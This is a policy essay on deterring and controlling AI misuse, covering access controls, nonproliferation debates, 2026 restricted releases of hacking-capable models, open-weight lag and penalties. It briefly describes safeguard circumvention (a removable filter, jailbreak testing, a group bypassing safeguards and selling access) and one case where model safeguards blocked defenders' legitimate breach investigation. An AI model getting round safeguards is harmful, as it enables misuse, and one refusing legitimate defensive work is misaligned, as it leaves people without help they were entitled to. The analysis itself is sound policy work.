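Hendrycks and colleagues also don't keep to their own division between intent and capability. They say that identity checks "act as a deterrent to malicious use" because they make access harder to get, which is deterrence by denial. Their plan for states also relies partly on denial, since a government that expects sabotage expects its project to fail. The contrast between denial and punishment is sharper, because a company can refuse a request without knowing who made it or what that person fears.

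How much a refusal deters depends on what people know about it. Wilner, Babb and Davis (2021), in *Four Things to Consider on the Future of AI-enabled Deterrence*, describe the problem this creates for governments that use AI to detect smugglers and other adversaries. If a government keeps its methods secret, nobody knows there is anything to fear, but explaining them teaches people how to get round them. When the European Union used AI to intercept human smugglers in the Mediterranean, the smugglers sent out misleading phone data to confuse the system. An official interviewed for the paper suggested disclosing that a system exists but keeping its workings secret. An AI company could do the same by announcing that it monitors for weapons work without publishing what sets off an alarm.

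### The risk that remains

A purely illustrative calculation shows how much a small gap in either deterrence or controls can matter. Suppose 1,000 people are willing and able to attack, and each one who is not stopped has an independent 5 per cent chance of success.

| Measures | Attackers left | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | Almost 100% |
| Deterrence that stops 99% | 10 | About 40% |
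| Controls that stop 99% | 10 | About 40% |
| Both, if independent | 0.1 on average | About 0.5% |

With 10 attackers left, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent. Even the extraordinary achievement of deterring 99 per cent of attackers would therefore leave about a 40 per cent chance of disaster. Controls that stop 99 per cent of attackers would leave the same chance. The arithmetic alone is no reason to prefer controls to deterrence, but it is a strong reason to want both.

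The 0.5 per cent figure depends on the two measures being independent, and they may not be. People whom no threat deters may also be the most persistent and skilled at getting past controls. If controls stopped only half of the 10 who remained after deterrence, the chance of at least one success would be about 23 per cent.

AI could also increase the number of people able to attack. If there were 10,000 of them, either measure alone would leave 100 attackers, and at least one would almost certainly succeed.

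The better argument for controls is that they don't depend on the attacker's motive. A filter that withholds instructions for making a pathogen works equally well against someone who fears prison and someone who hopes to die. Governments also know whom to approach, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and most of the computing power sits in large data centres. But a company can enforce safeguards only while users have to access the model through it. Early versions of Stable Diffusion, a downloadable image generator, came with a safety filter that users could switch off by deleting a few lines of code, as Anderljung and Hazell note.

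## The dispute over AI nonproliferation and the record of access controls, 2025 and 2026

Even a company with perfect safeguards controls only its own model, and sooner or later another developer will build one with the same abilities, usually for much less money. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner (2025) makes this central to her objection to Hendrycks and colleagues. Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, accepts most of what they say about the danger but doubts that anyone can keep a dangerous capability from attackers indefinitely.

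The cost of training the world's best model keeps rising, while the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls fast. Suppose a model that can help a novice make smallpox costs $100 million to train when it first appears, and that the cost falls by nine-tenths every year. After two years it costs $1 million, and after four years $10,000. A government that began by inspecting a handful of companies would eventually have to watch a large part of the population, and its controls would become less effective even as they became more intrusive. Toner imagines a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough and anyone with a big enough plot of land came under scrutiny.

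She estimated that a task needing a world-class computing cluster could often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated the delay at a year or less in its collection of findings, *Open-weight models*.

Toner wants to use the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare. Governments and companies could screen orders for synthetic DNA, build the capacity to produce vaccines quickly, and help power and water suppliers rework their security. Better forecasting would let this work start sooner, and limited controls would delay wide availability. Toner therefore supports keeping the newest models private for a while. She finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, also want little more than a delay of a year or two.

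### Defences that take longer than the buffer

Toner concedes that some defences may take longer to build than the buffer lasts, which is the hardest problem for her plan. If a defence takes 24 months and the buffer lasts 6, people are exposed for 18 months. Controls that extend the buffer to 12 months cut the exposure to 12 months, provided the defenders keep working. If the controls make defenders feel safe and they relax, the controls only delay the danger. If the defence takes only 4 months, the 6-month buffer is already long enough, and extending it burdens legitimate users without protecting anyone.

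Access controls are most useful where defences take a long time to deploy. A software company can release a patch overnight, although some customers will not install it. A new vaccine takes longer because it has to be tested in trials and manufactured.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, are more worried about how the controls would affect government. The two Princeton computer scientists were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers justify extraordinary state action. They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it targets harms that nobody has yet seen, burdens people who did not cause them, or relies on emergency powers instead of normal lawmaking. Keeping a model from the public because a few people might misuse it meets at least the first two criteria.

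Nuclear nonproliferation required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it could be enforced only because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that is hard to get around. By contrast, the main techniques for building AI are public, and rivals can match the best models within months. To enforce AI nonproliferation seriously, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of nonproliferation to say how far they would take such restrictions.

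Narayanan and Kapoor instead propose resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Programs that automatically search software for flaws have outperformed human researchers for years, and anyone, including attackers, could download them. Defenders nonetheless made them standard protective tools, helped by having deeper access than attackers to the systems being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the internet's early years were rough, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. For biology, they would focus on what an attacker must do after getting the information, such as buying materials and using specialised equipment.

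Chips are also a bottleneck, and the licences that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed would slow anyone trying to train a leading model from scratch, but they would do much less to slow someone who downloads a finished one. Supporters of controls can draw a stronger argument from Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of American government. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the results so far underwhelming. If hospitals and water companies will not be ready in time, even a crude restriction that gains a few months may be worth having. Failing to prevent attacks can also reduce people's freedom. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that terrorism after the invention of dynamite helped to expand FBI surveillance.

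### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried something close to what Toner had recommended. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the company gave it only to selected defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens, but set aside up to $100 million in credits to cover usage. Fortune (2026) reported that by 23 April an unauthorised group had gained access, partly through a contractor, but had not used the model for attacks.

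The buffer let the partners find flaws well before they could fix them. By June they had found more than 10,000 that were high-severity or critical, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes checking, disclosing and patching them as the new bottleneck. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care, bringing the total to roughly 200. But the company thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

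In the same 2 June announcement, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor any other developer it knew of had safeguards strong enough for a general release. On 9 June it released a model of the same class to the public and described the safeguards as robust enough. The company said it had been improving them for months, but an outsider cannot tell what changed in that week.

Anthropic offered the new model in two versions. The public one, Claude Fable 5, came with classifiers (separate AI systems) that check for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When they detect one, a weaker model answers instead, which happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Glasswing's partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the safeguards on hacking. Anthropic keeps all traffic on both versions for 30 days to detect attacks spread over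 many requests.

Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks ruling out such techniques is probably impossible, and aims to make them take so much time and so many resources that it can catch attackers before they do large-scale harm. Attackers who know this have some reason not to try, so this approach is deterrence by denial as well as defence.

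Three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either version, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. The order was extremely poorly targeted by Anderljung and Hazell's measure, because it ended all legitimate use of the two models to stop an unknown amount of misuse.

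The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order withheld very little from attackers.

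The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

Restrictions can also hinder defenders. When the AI platform Hugging Face was investigating a breach that involved OpenAI's models, safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests for help. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetting is supposed to prevent this. By November, security teams and life scientists could apply for access to the latest restricted model through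 verification programmes, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices about two-thirds below April's.

### How far behind the open-weight models were

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared in April 2026, the same month as Mythos Preview, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* counts both among the largest jumps in hacking ability since AISI began testing. The developer of a closed model can still monitor users and cut off their access, so the buffer that matters most ends when an open-weight model catches up.

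| Measurement | What it covers | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These figures do not show a steady trend, because the two organisations used different tests and models. Public tests may also understate how far open-weight models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that they lagged by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but by 8 to 10 months on those with private questions.

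A model that is a few months behind can still be much less capable. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model six months behind the best model could complete tasks only about 40 per cent as long.

In July, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights were due for release that month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model never gained full control of the target program in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. But in a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so this result shows a threat only to small, weakly protected systems. The model's safeguards did not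 stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

Z.ai took more care with its next model, GLM-5.3. In August it announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened safeguards, and give selected security partners access first. An observer quoted by the reporters Baptista and Chen knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that the restriction was temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register to use their most capable hacking models. Z.ai then released the weights and acknowledged that it could not control what people did with them.

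GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws. On Epoch AI's broader October measure, GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six or seven months earlier, which, counted back from August, means January or February, before Mythos Preview. By that measure, defenders still had some of the time that the restricted release gave them.

GLM-5.3 was still dangerous. Researchers at Epoch AI gave it security fixes for the Firefox browser that developers had published but not yet sent to users. From these it produced working exploits for six unpatched releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A published fix can thus show attackers how to target anyone who has not received it. Finding flaws early is of limited use if the fixes take weeks to reach users, and fixing them was what had held up Glasswing's partners.

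### Punishing users and developers

Companies also punish misuse after the event. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had banned the accounts of a criminal who used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them.

In December 2024 Microsoft sued members of a network it calls Storm-2139. They had used stolen customer credentials to get into its AI services, bypassed the safeguards and sold access to others, some of whom made sexual images of celebrities. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing referrals to prosecutors. After a court let the company seize a website central to the operation, suspected members began to blame one another, some of them in emails to Microsoft's lawyers.

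People who do that are evidently afraid of something, but this network was running a business, and its members belong with the weakly motivated groups that Trager and Zagorcheva recommended threatening with the loss of liberty and property. We can infer little from their fear about how someone planning a pandemic would react. Neither company's announcement gave figures on whether misuse fell afterwards. Such figures would be hard to interpret, because a banned user who disappears may have given up or may have downloaded an open-weight model. Terrorism research cannot fill the gap, because Fitzgerald's recalculation did not support the finding that arrests deter better than long sentences.

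AISI notes that once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer ban anyone from using it. The developer also has no record of users' requests to give the police, so misuse becomes harder to trace at the same time as the safeguards disappear.

Developers are much easier to find than malicious users, and American state laws direct their penalties at developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious incidents. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Both laws punish developers for their own failures of disclosure and care. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed presuming developers partly responsible for what malicious users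 do, but neither law includes that presumption.

The fines are also small. The strictest duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million, for which a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The order that deprived Anthropic of its two newest models for more than two weeks in June probably worried the company much more, but it came without a published standard that other developers could try to meet. Anthropic wants governments to be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process with clear rules.

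### Whether the United States and China could cooperate

A restriction in one country does little if attackers can use a model from another. In the Brookings collection, which came out of a dialogue held with Tsinghua University since 2019, Kyle Chan proposes that the United States and China agree on common safeguards for hacking, chemistry and biology, because attackers will otherwise look for the least restrictive system in either country. He also wants the two governments to share information about people who try to misuse AI, and to set up an emergency line. A terrorist group might disguise an attack on one country as coming from the other, and officials would need to establish this quickly, before anyone retaliated.

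Common safeguards would help only where users cannot remove them. To close the gap that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 exposed, the two governments would also have to agree on which model weights companies may release, and the Chinese contributors are wary of such limits. Qi Haotian opposes broad limits on the spread of AI capabilities, which could hold back poorer countries, and prefers small steps aimed at specific dangers such as pathogen design. Zheng Lefeng also rejects comprehensive bans on technology and wants to concentrate on the most catastrophic uses. These positions leave room for an agreement on a model with expert knowledge of viruses, but would make it hard to agree on a general-purpose model that is good at programming and can also hack.

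Zheng thinks cooperation is easier on this subject than on most, because neither government would have to limit its own AI development. But the two governments have little record of cooperating on AI. Their first official talks on it, in Geneva in May 2024, produced nothing substantive. Later that year their presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, an agreement Zheng calls largely symbolic. Michael O'Hanlon, an American contributor, doubts that such efforts can succeed while the major powers are deploying advanced technologies against each other.

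Sharing information about attackers looks like the most modest of Chan's proposals, and the two countries have cooperated to a limited degree on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs. It would ease the return address problem, because an attacker in one country may have left traces with a company in the other. But each government would have to trust the other's account of who is dangerous and be willing to hand over what its own companies know about those people.
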